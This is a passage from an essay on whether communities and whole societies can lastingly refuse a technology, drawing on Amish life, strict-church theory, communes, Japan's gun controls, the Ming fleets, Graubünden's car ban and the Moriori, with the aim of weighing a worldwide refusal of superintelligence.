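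Nobody knows how many deaths result from these choices. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2019 that life expectancy and infant mortality in these communities were unknown. Claims that the Amish lose no years of life by their choices, or that they lose many, are therefore guesses.

Refusing technology can also bring medical gains. Amish adults report less asthma, high blood pressure and diabetes than other Pennsylvanians, although people who are rarely tested also get fewer diagnoses. There is good evidence that the older Amish way of farming helps prevent asthma, though the Amish didn't choose it for that reason. Michelle Stein and colleagues (2016) compared Amish children in Indiana with Hutterite children in South Dakota, who have similar ancestry and also live on farms. The Hutterites use large modern machines and keep their cattle away from their homes, while the Amish work with horses and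 live close to their barns. About 5% of the Amish children had asthma, compared with 21% of the Hutterite children, and dust from Amish houses protected mice from a similar condition.

### People who left

Miller and colleagues drew their sample from church directories, so it excluded people who had left. This matters more for churches that keep fewer of their children. Suppose that 90% of a church's adult members are satisfied. If the church keeps 85 of every 100 children, about 77 of the original 100 become satisfied members. If it keeps 60, the number falls to 54. Some of those who left may be happy elsewhere, but their happiness can't be credited to the church's way of life.

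Former members have written memoirs that describe what they missed. Saloma Miller Furlong, who grew up Amish in Ohio, left at 20 to get away from violence at home. She longed for more schooling, and earned a college degree in middle age. Ira Wagler left his parents' farm in Iowa in the middle of the night when he was 17. He came back several times, partly because he feared for his soul, and left for good at 26. Neither describes the lack of machines as the main problem.

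The forbidden machines mattered a great deal to Shulem Deen, a Skverer Hasid in New Square, the village whose rabbis later banned AI. In *All Who Go Do Not Return* (2015), he describes secretly listening to the radio, then using the public library and later the internet, which introduced him to ideas and people he could not have encountered in the village. The community expelled him for heresy in 2005. After he left, he lost his relationship with his five children.

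A rule against the internet partly restricts what members may find out. Someone without a car can ride in a neighbour's van, but someone who may not go online can lose access to whole subjects and the people who discuss them.

Memoirs have the opposite bias from church directories. People who were unhappy and write well are the most likely to publish one, while a man who left at 20 to drive a truck and visits his parents every Sunday probably won't. Hoffman, who was still a member but living away from home, told Kelly about his childhood with what Kelly calls "a fervent wistfulness."

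### Faith, family or fewer machines

Even where members are clearly doing well, refusing technology may not be the reason. The Amish also have a shared faith, large families nearby, steady work and help when they fall ill, and any of these could explain low rates of depression.

Evidence from people who never refused a technology suggests that such ties matter a great deal. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024) covers Indigenous and other local communities in 19 places, most of which have very little money. In some of these places, people were on average as satisfied with their lives as people in the richest countries. The researchers point to support from others, trust, and relations with family and nature. So people can be very satisfied without many machines. But these communities mostly lack machines because they are poor or remote, and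 they might be just as satisfied if they had more.

Defenders of refusal have a good reply, that the ties depend on the refusal. Amish families live near one another because a horse can travel only so far in a day. The Weaverland Mennonites might still have ties that they formed before they had cars and that their grandchildren will lose. A far larger share of children leave lenient Amish groups, which fits this idea but also fits Kraybill's explanation that those children have less far to go to join the outside world. Settling the matter would require following similar churches for several generations after one of them adopted a technology. The Mennonite split of 1927 comes close to such a comparison, and almost a century later the church that accepted the car still exists and its members say they are content.

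Much of the evidence is also out of date. The Amish answered Biswas-Diener's survey before smartphones existed. From 2017 to 2019, Neriya-Ben Shahar interviewed women who didn't use the internet, and even then her assistant had trouble finding any because so many of her neighbours and friends had recently gone online. An official survey cited by Neriya-Ben Shahar and colleagues found that 47% of ultra-Orthodox Israelis used the internet to look for information in 2020. Those who still refuse are a shrinking group with unusually strong convictions, so we can't judge from their accounts what the rest of their communities would lose by refusing.

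### A price that most members accept

The evidence best supports the claim that members think their way of life is worth what they give up for it. Most young Amish people join, most members say they are satisfied, and the women whom Neriya-Ben Shahar and her colleagues interviewed described in detail what they lose and still chose to accept it. But this claim covers only adults who stayed, and they accepted a whole way of life with people they love. It doesn't follow that they think each refusal is worthwhile by itself.

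The claim that members feel no loss is true only of some people and some devices. It is true of the Amish woman who felt no temptation, but not of Blumi or Freida.

Members' own decisions show that they give up things they value when they refuse a technology. When Amish churches accepted refrigeration, for example, their members judged that they were losing too much by going without it. The members of a district can also misjudge what they lose by refusing, as parents in Mifflin County may be doing with newborn screening.

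Defenders of refusal may be right that giving up cars is a small loss, since a member can hire a driver. It is harder to call the loss small for a child with a treatable disease that nobody detected, or for Deen, who had to choose between his questions and his children. No one has measured these losses on a common scale, so the score of 95 out of 100 for a life of refusal remains a guess, even for the Amish.

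## Whether refusal works only for a minority

The people who accept these losses live in countries where almost everyone else uses the machines they refuse. Their neighbours run the hospitals they use, buy the furniture they make and take in anyone who leaves. If refusal works only because of those neighbours, the argument from the Amish fails at its fourth premise, that humanity can do whatever a community can do.

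### What the Amish buy from everyone else

Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium that the Amish do not mine the metal in their mowers, refine their kerosene, make the solar panels on their roofs, weave their cotton or train their own doctors. They also refuse to serve in the armed forces. If they had to supply all their own energy, fibre, metal and lumber, he writes, their communities "would hardly be civilized."

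That goes too far, because American farmers of the early 19th century lived on locally made cloth, iron and lumber, and they were civilized. But a country made up only of Amish districts would find it very hard to make solar panels or antibiotics, or to staff a modern hospital. Around 1900, nearly one American child in five died before age five. An all-Amish country could probably survive, but would be much poorer and sicker than the Amish are now.

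The Amish give back to the society they depend on. Kelly says that few people volunteer more often or with more skill. They also pay for what they use with money they earn from milk, furniture and building work. Everyone relies on things other people make, so the Amish shouldn't be criticised for it, but their dependence is a reason to doubt that their health and contentment show what life would be like if everyone lived as they do.

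Refusal to serve in the army is harder to make up for. In 1948 Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, excused about 400 yeshiva students from military service so they could keep studying, which made little difference to the army. By June 2024, when Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to start drafting such students, about 63,000 men were eligible, and the exemption had become one of the most bitter disputes in Israeli politics.

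The Amish also learn about new machines by watching people who use them. The British online magazine UnHerd notes that these users range from the more accommodating Mennonites to people with no religion. If everyone refused a technology at once, nobody could learn this way whether refusing it was a mistake.

None of this is a strong objection to giving up superintelligence in particular. The Amish depend on existing technologies that other people operate. A humanity that never built superintelligence would still have everything it has today, including its mines, factories and hospitals. Dependence would become a problem only if people came to need something that only a superintelligence could provide, such as a defence against an engineered disease.

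### Why a costly rule can make a church worth joining

Refusal may also depend on outsiders, if Laurence Iannaccone is right that strict churches demand sacrifices to keep out people who would take without giving. *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) quotes him as writing that strictness "enables a group to offer more benefits to current and potential members."

Suppose a valley has two churches, each with five devoted members and five half-hearted ones. A devoted member spends her Saturdays helping the others. This uses up 3 points of her time and effort and gives every member of her church, including her, 1 point of benefit. Half-hearted members never help. Everyone therefore receives 5 points, which leaves a devoted member with 2 after subtracting her effort and a half-hearted member with all 5.

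Now one church forbids cars. A devoted member loses only 2 points from the ban because she seldom goes anywhere, but a half-hearted member loses 12 because most of what he enjoys is in the city. All the devoted people join the strict church, where each receives 10 points of help and keeps 5 after subtracting the effort of helping others and the loss from the ban. No half-hearted person follows them, since 10 points of help would not make up for losing 12. The half-hearted all end up in the other church, where nobody helps anybody.

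Finally, if both churches forbid cars, a person's choice of church no longer shows whether they are devoted. The two kinds of people mix again, and everyone bears the burden of the ban.

| | Devoted member | Half-hearted member |
|---|---|---|
| Neither church forbids cars | 2 | 5 |
| One church forbids cars | 5 | 0 |
| Both churches forbid cars | 0 | −7 |

The devoted members gain from the ban only while another church allows cars. If everybody has to obey it, the devoted and the half-hearted are both worse off than with no ban. Even when only one church has the ban, the devoted gain partly because the half-hearted lose help they used to get without giving any in return.

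In the theory, a rule that makes the alternatives worse also makes church work more attractive, an effect the example leaves out. A man who can't drive to the city on Saturday gives up less by helping to build his neighbour's barn, and that would be just as true if nobody in the country had a car. So a universal ban might still bring neighbours closer together, as Berry and McKibben would expect. It would lose only the benefit that comes from sorting people.

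*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested both effects in a laboratory, to see whether they work among strangers with no shared religion. Each player received ten tokens and joined a group of four. A player earned one experimental dollar for each token he kept, while each token he gave to the group paid 40 cents to every member, or $1.60 in all. Each player would earn $16 if they all gave everything and $10 if they all kept everything, but a player could always earn more by keeping his own tokens. In a post for Oxford University Press (2013), the experimenters compared this to communes and cults, which can provide for their members only if everyone contributes.

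In another version of the game, players could ask for the tokens they kept to be worth less, anywhere from 95 cents down to 55. The experimenters grouped players who gave similar answers and set the value of their kept tokens at the group's average. A selfish player had no reason to ask for a low value, yet some players did, and they gave more to their groups than other players did. They also earned more on average, though they ran a greater risk of losing money.

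The experimenters formed the groups by ranking the answers and broke ties at random. If every player had asked for 55 cents, the groups would have been random, and the sacrifice would have revealed nothing about anyone. Giving up cars likewise reveals nothing about anyone in the valley where both churches forbid them.

The theory fits the Amish imperfectly. Almost all their growth comes from their own children, so their rules screen very few strangers. The rules do screen the children, who decide as young adults whether to accept the Ordnung, but this also depends on there being another life for those who say no. If the theory is even partly right, some of the closeness that members value comes from being different from the people around them. If all of humanity gave up superintelligence, which no one has ever had, it would not create this kind of closeness, because no group would be set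 apart.

### Sending people away

An Amish district has no police and can keep its rule without locking anyone up. Its last resort is to shun a member who breaks his vow, and he can then move to town and buy a car. Whole groups that disagree can also separate. The Young Center lists the wish to resolve church or leadership conflicts among the reasons Amish families found new settlements. In Lancaster County, disputes have recently produced several new church factions, some much more progressive than others, according to Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026).

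Exclusion deters people only if life elsewhere is worse. The anthropologists Sosis and Alcorta, in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred*, expect ostracism to be a weaker deterrent where people can easily move to another group. A commenter on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, claims that groups such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews achieve community by making it so hard to leave that most members won't. This is too strong for Amish teenagers, who can decline baptism without being shunned, but it fits Shulem Deen, who lost his children by leaving. A church that relies on exclusion therefore needs an outside world that will take people in, but that most members would rather not join.

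Humanity as a whole can't expel people, so a worldwide rule would have to rely on fines, prisons and pressure between governments. Such a rule is still possible, because countries enforce laws against murder and tax evasion without letting anyone opt out. But the Amish have no experience of enforcing a rule on people who never accepted it, so evidence that it can be done has to come from elsewhere, such as national bans.

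Exclusion would also be useless against the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. If a country banned superintelligence, an engineer who left and built it abroad would still endanger everyone at home.

### The communes

Kelly's generation tried to refuse technology with much less religion and mostly without vows. As the hippies moved back from their domes to suburban garages and lofts, many turned what they had learned into businesses. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, remembered that "Do your own thing" easily became "Start your own business." Kelly says he knows hundreds of people who left communes and eventually started technology companies in Silicon Valley.

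Kelly's explanation, that the simple life offered too few choices, can't be complete, because Amish teenagers also know about cities and most of them stay. The Amish have a common faith, a public promise and a penalty for breaking it, and most communes had none of these. Kelly's acquaintances are also an unusual group, since a man who later edited *Wired* would know many people who founded companies.

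Miller writes in *The Evolution of American Spiritual Communities, 1965–2009* that new religious movements formed thousands of communities in the United States after 1965, and that quite a few continued after their founders stopped leading them. The survivors changed in form and outlook, so a commune that still exists may no longer refuse what it once refused.

In a 1972 study, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter looked at 19th-century American communes for lessons that new ones could use. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, and found that the successful ones demanded more of their members, such as shared income, common worship, or giving up sex or alcohol.

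Richard Sosis later compared 200 communes of the same century and found that religious ones were about four times as likely as secular ones to survive any given year. To see whether strict rules explained the difference, Sosis and Bressler counted the demands that 83 communes made on their members (*Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, 2003). Their list of 22 kinds of demand included rules about coffee, jewellery, photographs and the use of certain technologies. The 30 religious communes made seven of these demands on average, and the 53 secular ones made three. Religious communes with more rules lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of rules made no difference.

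This counts against the idea that refusing machines will hold a group together by itself. Sosis and Alcorta suggest that religious rules last because they rest on claims that nobody can disprove. Members of a secular commune may discover that their ban on tractors serves no purpose, but a religious group can't disprove its belief that God forbids them.

An experiment on Israeli kibbutzim, or collective settlements, supports the idea that shared worship matters. Sosis and Bradley Ruffle anonymously paired members of the same kibbutz and gave each pair access to an envelope containing 100 shekels. Each member decided how much to take, and whatever was left grew by half before the pair shared it. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and the men who prayed together every day accounted for much of the difference.

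Newer evidence points the other way. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took other factors into account. Survival depended instead on how many people a commune had, whether it owned its land and how long it had already lasted. Religion may still have an indirect effect, because a shared faith may help a commune recruit members and buy land, and an analysis that holds size and ownership constant would hide that help. But the result shows that a secular commune with enough people and its own land can do well.

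Private property may help too. In *The Success of American Communes*, Thies studied 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937 and found that devout Protestant sects did better than others, as did communes that let members keep some property. The Amish are devout Protestants and let members own property.

Lasting a long time is only one kind of success. Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, objected that Kanter's 25-year test ignores whether a commune achieved what its members wanted. They surveyed existing communities and received 215 usable replies. Of the communities that described how they made decisions, 72% reported using consensus. How a community made decisions mattered more than any other factor to how highly it rated itself. Usually only one member replied for each community, so some of these ratings may be flattering. Still, the finding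 fits the Amish, whose members all have a vote on the Ordnung.

So secular groups can survive, but there is little evidence that demanding rules last long in them. Humanity has no common faith to support a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban might need one less than a rule about coffee does, because its supporters can point to a danger that threatens people of any faith or none. But someone who stopped believing in the danger would have no other reason to obey.

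### How large the Amish could become

The number of Amish children is the best evidence that refusal can spread beyond a small minority. The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, about 10,200 more than a year earlier. Couples have five or more children on average, and most of the children join the church.

The Amish population would have to double a little more than six times to reach 34 million, a tenth of today's U.S. population of roughly 340 million. At the Young Center's usual rate of one doubling every 20 years, that would take about 127 years, until the 2150s. At last year's growth rate of 2.5%, it would take about 178 years. Both calculations assume that the rest of the population stays the same size.

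Amish population growth has probably been slowing. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a book by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, gives about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, which implies a doubling every 16 years. The Young Center's counts since 2017 imply a doubling about every 22 years, and last year's growth alone implies one every 28. A single year can mislead because the estimates depend partly on when Amish newspapers mention a new settlement.

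Land is one likely reason. According to Amish America, high prices drive families out of Lancaster County, and the estimated population around Holmes County, Ohio, fell from 39,040 to 38,775 last year, though a change in counting may explain that. The Amish founded 43 new settlements elsewhere, including one in Alabama, where none had lived for about a century. Districts now average about 128 people, so 34 million Amish would need some 265,000 districts, compared with 3,285 today. When land was scarce before, the Amish moved from farms into workshops and went on having large families.

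This growth also doesn't show that other people would choose to live this way. Very few people from outside join, so the Amish could become a tenth of the country without persuading any outsiders.

### Friction with the neighbours' rules

A growing minority comes into conflict with more of the host society's rules. New settlements can revive a local economy, but Amish America notes that they also damage roads and raise safety concerns. In Kentucky in 2011, a county jailed several Swartzentruber men who had refused to pay fines for driving buggies without the orange triangle that marks slow vehicles. They considered the bright colour immodest. The state changed its law the next year to let them use reflective tape.

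Plumbing has caused a longer dispute. Fillmore County, Minnesota, required modern septic systems for household wash water. Swartzentruber Amish families there said their religion forbade such systems and offered to filter the water through basins of wood chips instead. State officials threatened to remove them from their homes. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court told the Minnesota courts to reconsider the case, and in 2023 the state's Court of Appeals ruled for the families.

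Both disputes ended in an exemption, and exemptions place little burden on others when few people need them. Wash water from a few dozen farms is unlikely to do much harm to a county's wells. If a tenth of the country filtered its water through wood chips, paid nothing into Social Security and left school at 14, everyone else would notice the burden and might become less accommodating. Israel's dispute over the draft has followed much the same course.

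### Hanson's insular, fertile groups

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks such groups may eventually stop being minorities. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *The Insular Fertile Future*, he argues that fertility has been falling for centuries as societies grow richer, and that the world's elite culture spreads the trend through the media by celebrating careers more than parenthood. If the population halved every two generations, seven billion people would die out in roughly 1,600 years. Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely, because groups that keep having children will replace those that don't. The replacements will probably be groups that have many children and are insular enough to keep their young people from joining the low-fertility majority.

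He doubted that today's examples qualify, since a large share of their young people leave. The numbers for the Amish are more favourable than he thought. If a couple has five children and 85% of them join the church, the couple adds about 4.25 members to the next generation, roughly twice the number needed to replace themselves. Even if only 40% joined, the church would roughly hold its size.

A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a more serious objection, that small rural communities cannot grow to 300 million people. Either they run out of affordable land and have smaller families, or they move to cities, where they are exposed to mainstream culture and its low birth rates. The Haredim are a partial counterexample, because they still have large families in Jerusalem and Brooklyn.

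Hanson has since grown gloomier. A commenter on the blog Jabberwocking quotes him as expecting the world's population and economy to shrink for several centuries and innovation to stop, until "Amish-like insular fertile subcultures" take over, much as Christians did in the Roman Empire.

Hanson's argument supports refusal less than it seems to. He expects groups to grow if they have many children and keep them as members, and such groups need not refuse machines. He thinks they will isolate their members through some combination of genes, culture and technology, so a sect that used AI to teach its children and filter their news might outgrow one that refused modern technology. He also calls the outcome a win only compared with extinction, and worries about how much of the dominant culture would be lost.

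An Amish majority would also come too late to settle the question of superintelligence, which companies are trying to build now. And it would have no larger society to rely on. Some Amish would have to refine the kerosene, train as surgeons and decide what to do about the army, and they could not do all of that with eight years of schooling.

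## Whole societies that gave up a technology

A country that refuses a technology has no surrounding society to supply what it lacks, and it has to apply its rule to people who never agreed to it. Amish districts have never been in that position, so evidence that humanity could follow the Amish has to come from larger groups. Writers, including McKibben in *Enough*, usually cite Japan, which supposedly gave up guns for two centuries, and China, which stopped sending out the largest fleets in the world. The Swiss canton of Graubünden, whose voters kept cars off its roads until 1925, is less famous but easier to check. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands gave up killing rather than a machine, but their neighbours had not given it up.

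### Japan and the gun

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths soon copied them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then abandoned them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his account, Japanese weaponry was arguably ahead of Europe's, yet the country gave up guns from 1637 until Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin hoped this would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, he wrote that Japan's experiment "should be a model for the whole world."

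Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have rejected the story that Japan gave up guns, according to Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). The story usually starts with a 1588 order by Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan, telling villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. Enomoto says the order was really about who could carry swords, because Hideyoshi wanted to separate warriors from farmers. Officials still let villagers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops.

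Villagers often had more guns than warriors. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. In 1633, the lord of Kumamoto ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and penalised those who did not.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, restricted how people made and used guns. They licensed a few centres of production and made gunsmiths seek approval for orders. Workshops in Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700, and the design of the guns hardly changed. Villages registered their guns and decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village thought him selfish and gave it to somebody else.

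An order of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also tacitly agreed not to shoot at each other, so protesting farmers fired their guns only as signals. The main exception was the uprising of 1637–38 in Shimabara and Amakusa, where government forces are thought to have killed most of some 37,000 rebels and family members. Officials confiscated 324 guns from survivors in one of the affected domains, and a new lord returned them in 1639.

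The Japanese kept their guns but stopped using them in war, mainly because the wars had ended. This is good evidence that a strong government can license a dangerous tool and keep its use mostly peaceful for two centuries, but poor evidence that a country can give one up. Enomoto traces Japan's strict gun laws today to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to the shoguns. During the occupation, the authorities collected nearly 900,000 swords and 400,000 rifles within months.

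The shogunate's ban on large ships is a better example of refusal. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade its subjects to build large ocean-going ships or to leave the country. It lifted the shipbuilding ban in 1853, within months of Perry's arrival.

### The treasure fleets

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. In McKibben's account, as Ronald Bailey retells it in Reason, the fleet had 300 huge ships and nearly 30,000 men, and the emperors then burned it, destroyed the records and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. McKibben concluded that "a great people turned its back on a promising technology."

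Historians usually give a less dramatic account of how the voyages ended. The Yongle emperor, who launched them, died in 1424, and his successor suspended them as too expensive. One more expedition sailed in the 1430s. After that, the court spent its money on the northern frontier, where the Mongols were a danger. Zheng He was a palace eunuch, and officials who disliked the eunuchs did not want to revive his project. Most of the ships rotted. Decades later, an official seems to have hidden or destroyed some of the records to prevent another expedition.

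The first Ming emperor introduced strict laws against private voyages in the 1370s, a generation before Zheng He sailed, to control smugglers and pirates. Merchants often ignored the laws, and the government relaxed them in 1567, partly because they had driven so many coastal traders into smuggling. China therefore never gave up seafaring. The court cancelled an expensive state programme, much as the United States stopped sending people to the Moon after 1972, and no later emperor restarted it.

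The cancellation was easy to enforce because only the court could pay for fleets on that scale. We can learn little from it about how a society could refuse something that many people want and can afford.

### Graubünden and the car

On 17 August 1900, the government of Graubünden, the largest Swiss canton by area but one with few people, banned cars from every road because they had endangered the mail coaches and other traffic. *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), a Swiss Federal Court judgment on a challenge to the ban, describes how the government and parliament repeatedly tried to loosen the rule and the voters stopped them.

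In 1906, parliament voted to open certain roads to drivers who paid a fee of 50 francs, but voters rejected this the following year. In 1910, parliament opened a single stretch, from the cantonal border to Chur, the capital. Opponents collected signatures for a new law, which voters passed in March 1911. It banned cars, lorries and motorcycles on all roads and took away the government's power to make exceptions. In March 1920, voters rejected another limited opening by 14,644 votes to 6,754.

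The opponents had practical reasons. The roads were gravel, the cars raised clouds of dust, and a frightened horse could take a carriage over the edge of a mountain pass. Landwehr (2024) explains in *Graubünden*, on the Swiss National Museum's blog, that villages maintained many of the roads, often without pay. The first motorists were mostly rich visitors, and campaigners used the resentment this caused. On one poster, quoted in Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*, they asked voters whether they wanted to sell the freedom of their roads to "foreign braggarts." Hauliers feared for their livelihoods, and the canton had invested heavily in its railway.

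Drivers had to stop at the border and hire horses or oxen to tow their cars. The owner of Tarasp Castle could start his engine only on his own land.

Outside events then weakened the ban. During the First World War, the army took many of the horses, and the federal government used its emergency powers to let Graubünden license vehicles for carrying food and fuel, though only 22 received permits. Doctors wanted cars to reach patients in remote valleys. In 1919, the federal post office started a bus service between Reichenau and Flims, which the canton could not forbid. The bus cut the journey by two hours and 50 minutes. Many people first rode in a motor vehicle on such a bus, according to Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*. Resorts that had once advertised their quiet began to worry about losing guests.

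The voters changed their minds gradually. Sources count between seven and ten votes. In June 1923, a popular vote opened some roads for a trial period, according to an official notice that Zwischengas reproduces from the motoring press of the time, so Swissinfo can't be right that voters refused every relaxation until the last vote. When the trial expired at the end of 1924, the law of 1911 came back into force. On 21 June 1925, 52% voted to end the ban. Some people suspected that the government had chosen a June date because many farmers would be up in the mountains with their cattle, according to Steiner (2025), in *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*.

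Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province, banned cars in 1908, when it had seven. An estimated 90% of voters in a 1913 plebiscite wanted to keep the ban. The government then let school districts opt out one at a time, so some drivers had to have their cars towed across districts that still had the ban. The ban was gone by 1919.

### Who was asked

Bailey objected that in the Asian examples nobody consulted the people who had to live with the decision. "The peasants didn't relinquish firearms; their masters did it for them," he wrote of Japan, and he thought China's rulers had acted to keep control of their subjects.

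He was right that rulers decided, but he took McKibben's facts for granted. Japanese villagers had plenty of guns and enforced many of the controls themselves. China's emperor had not consulted anyone about sending out the fleets either, and taxpayers might well have been glad to stop paying for them. Still, neither case is evidence that a population would vote to refuse a technology.

Graubünden does give such evidence. Its government wanted to admit some cars and ordinary voters overruled it, which is the opposite of what Bailey describes. The voters also knew what they were refusing, at least by reputation, since cars were common elsewhere in Switzerland. L. Kofmel of Chur and other motorists complained to the Federal Court that a total ban violated their freedom of trade and personal liberty. The court rejected the complaint because the ban rested on serious public interests, such as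 safety and health, and not on mere dislike of something new. It said it was not its role to decide whether those interests outweighed the advantages of the car.

But the Graubünden example is only a partial answer to the objection. Women could not vote in cantonal matters until 1972, so half the adults had no say. The 6,754 men who voted for a limited opening in 1920 had to obey the majority. Amish members, by contrast, promise to obey before the rules apply to them. Bailey would say that a majority has no more right than an emperor to make personal choices for other people.

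Cars are a poor example of a personal choice, however, because a man who drives down a gravel road covers his neighbours in dust and frightens their horses. Either the driver or the neighbours will lose something, and a vote is a fair way to decide which.

Graubünden's voters also had far less at stake than voters in a worldwide referendum would. A resident who badly wanted to drive could keep a car across the border or move to Zurich. Factories in Germany and France kept making and improving cars despite the ban, so when the voters changed their minds, better cars were available than the ones they had refused.

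### The Moriori

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 770 km south-east of mainland New Zealand, hundreds of years ago. After bloody fighting between the islanders, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua permanently banned murder and cannibalism, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The islanders kept Nunuku's Law through generations of isolation, with no king to enforce it. They still kept it after British ships began arriving in 1791, followed by sealers and whalers, some of whom settled among them.

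In November and December 1835, about 900 people of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship in search of land, armed with guns. The Moriori held a council at Te Awapātiki, where some argued that the law did not suit this danger, but the council decided that Moriori would not kill. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the newcomers walked across the islands to claim them, killed between a sixth and a fifth of the Moriori, more than 200 people, and enslaved the rest. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* puts the deaths at about 300. Disease and slavery killed many more, and by the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori remained.

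These figures imply that there were between 1,000 and 1,800 Moriori in 1835, so they probably outnumbered the invaders. The Moriori might have won a fight, although the invaders had firearms and experience of war.

The Moriori had renounced an act rather than a technology, since they could still have attacked with the clubs and stones they had. Their case is therefore not direct evidence about giving up a machine, but it is relevant to a group that gives up a means of defence while its neighbours keep theirs. The law worked for as long as everyone who could reach the islands kept it, and it gave no protection against people who had never accepted it.

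The Moriori case also bears on what counts as a loss. Moriori later took pride that none of them had killed a Māori. For someone who believes that killing is always wrong, keeping the law was worth the consequences, and the invaders were the ones who broke a moral rule. But the council also decided for the children, who would grow up as slaves. Davis and Solomon stress that the Moriori survived as a people. In 2020, Moriori descendants signed a settlement with the Crown over its historical failings.

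### What made refusal last

The four societies had different things in their favour.

| | Isolation | Rivals | Who decided | How visible a breach was | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, controls on guns | sea, and limits on foreign contact | none that threatened invasion until the 1850s | shoguns and lords | a hidden gun was easy to miss, a battle was not | about 250 years |
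| China, state fleets | little | strong on land, weak at sea | emperor and officials | a new fleet would be impossible to hide | the court never resumed them |
| Graubünden, cars | almost none | other tourist regions | male voters | anyone could hear a car | 25 years |
| Moriori, killing | extreme until 1791 | none until 1835 | custom and councils | everyone would know | centuries |

These societies could give up a technology mainly because they faced little pressure from rivals to keep it. Japan could let its guns stagnate because nobody was preparing to invade, and the shogunate changed its policy on ships almost as soon as an invasion became possible. The Ming court could do without great fleets because the danger came by land. Graubünden faced no military threat, but competition for tourists turned some early supporters of its car ban against it.

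Isolation helped societies go without a technology mainly by keeping rivals away. It also kept people from seeing what they were missing, which may be why Graubünden's ban on cars, in the middle of Europe, was much shorter-lived than the restrictions in Japan. The bus to Flims probably changed more minds in Graubünden than any argument about cars.

A society does not always need a single authority to give up a technology. The shogun and the emperor could impose a refusal quickly, but they or their successors could reverse it just as quickly. The Moriori had no central ruler and kept their law for centuries. In Graubünden, the authorities kept trying to weaken the ban on cars, and it lasted longer because they shared power with the voters. But the canton did need federal permission. When Switzerland joined an international agreement on cars in 1910, the federal parliament expressly protected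 the right of cantons to ban them, with Graubünden in mind. A later constitutional amendment let the federal government open important through roads even if a canton objected, so when Graubünden voted in 1925, the federal government could already partly override its ban.

Three of the four refusals were easy to check, because people would notice a car in a mountain village, a fleet of giant ships being built, or a killing on a small island. Japan's controls on guns were harder to enforce, because a matchlock is small and any competent smith could make one. Near the end of the Tokugawa period, more and more landless people and outlaws had unlicensed guns. The government resorted to amnesties, in which it registered illegal guns without punishing their owners.

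These cases may also give too gloomy a picture, because historians notice refusals that end dramatically. If a society quietly declined to develop something and no other society developed it either, there would be no invasion or referendum to write about. That kind of restraint, as with biological weapons, needs separate treatment.

### What refusal cost, and who paid

Perrin claimed that Japan had proved a no-growth economy to be "perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life." The historian Richard Watt, reviewing the book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), could not see how Japan's giving up guns proved that. He was right to doubt it, because Japan's population roughly doubled in the 17th century, so its economy was growing for much of the period, and guns had little to do with that growth.

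Ordinary Japanese people gained from two centuries without war. The country was still full of guns, and Enomoto credits the peace to courts that settled disputes, harsh punishments and the bargain between lords and villagers. The controls on gun-making mostly benefited the shoguns, who wanted to keep any lord from rearming. The controls hurt gunsmiths, many of whom went into debt or changed trades.

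The people most harmed by Japan's decision to give up guns were born long after it was made. When Perry's steamships entered Edo Bay, Japan had no navy that could stop them. Treaties in the 1850s opened its ports, exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its power to set tariffs, which it did not fully recover until 1911. The shogunate fell in 1868 to rebels with modern imported rifles. Guns were only a small part of what the Japanese had to catch up on, but they learned fast, and in 1905 their navy destroyed a Russian fleet.

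Abandoning its fleets harmed China less than people often suppose. Ming coastal forces beat Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522 and then copied their cannon. Britain won the Opium War some 400 years after Zheng He's last voyage, and the Qing dynasty, which lost it, had had plenty of time to build a navy. The people harmed by the Ming restrictions were the coastal families who could no longer trade legally.

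In Graubünden, the car ban benefited pedestrians, hauliers, the railway, and villagers who would have had to pay for better roads. It harmed patients who waited for a doctor on horseback and people who walked because they could not afford a carriage. Nobody has compared the number of lives that faster doctors would have saved with the number that early motorists would have taken.

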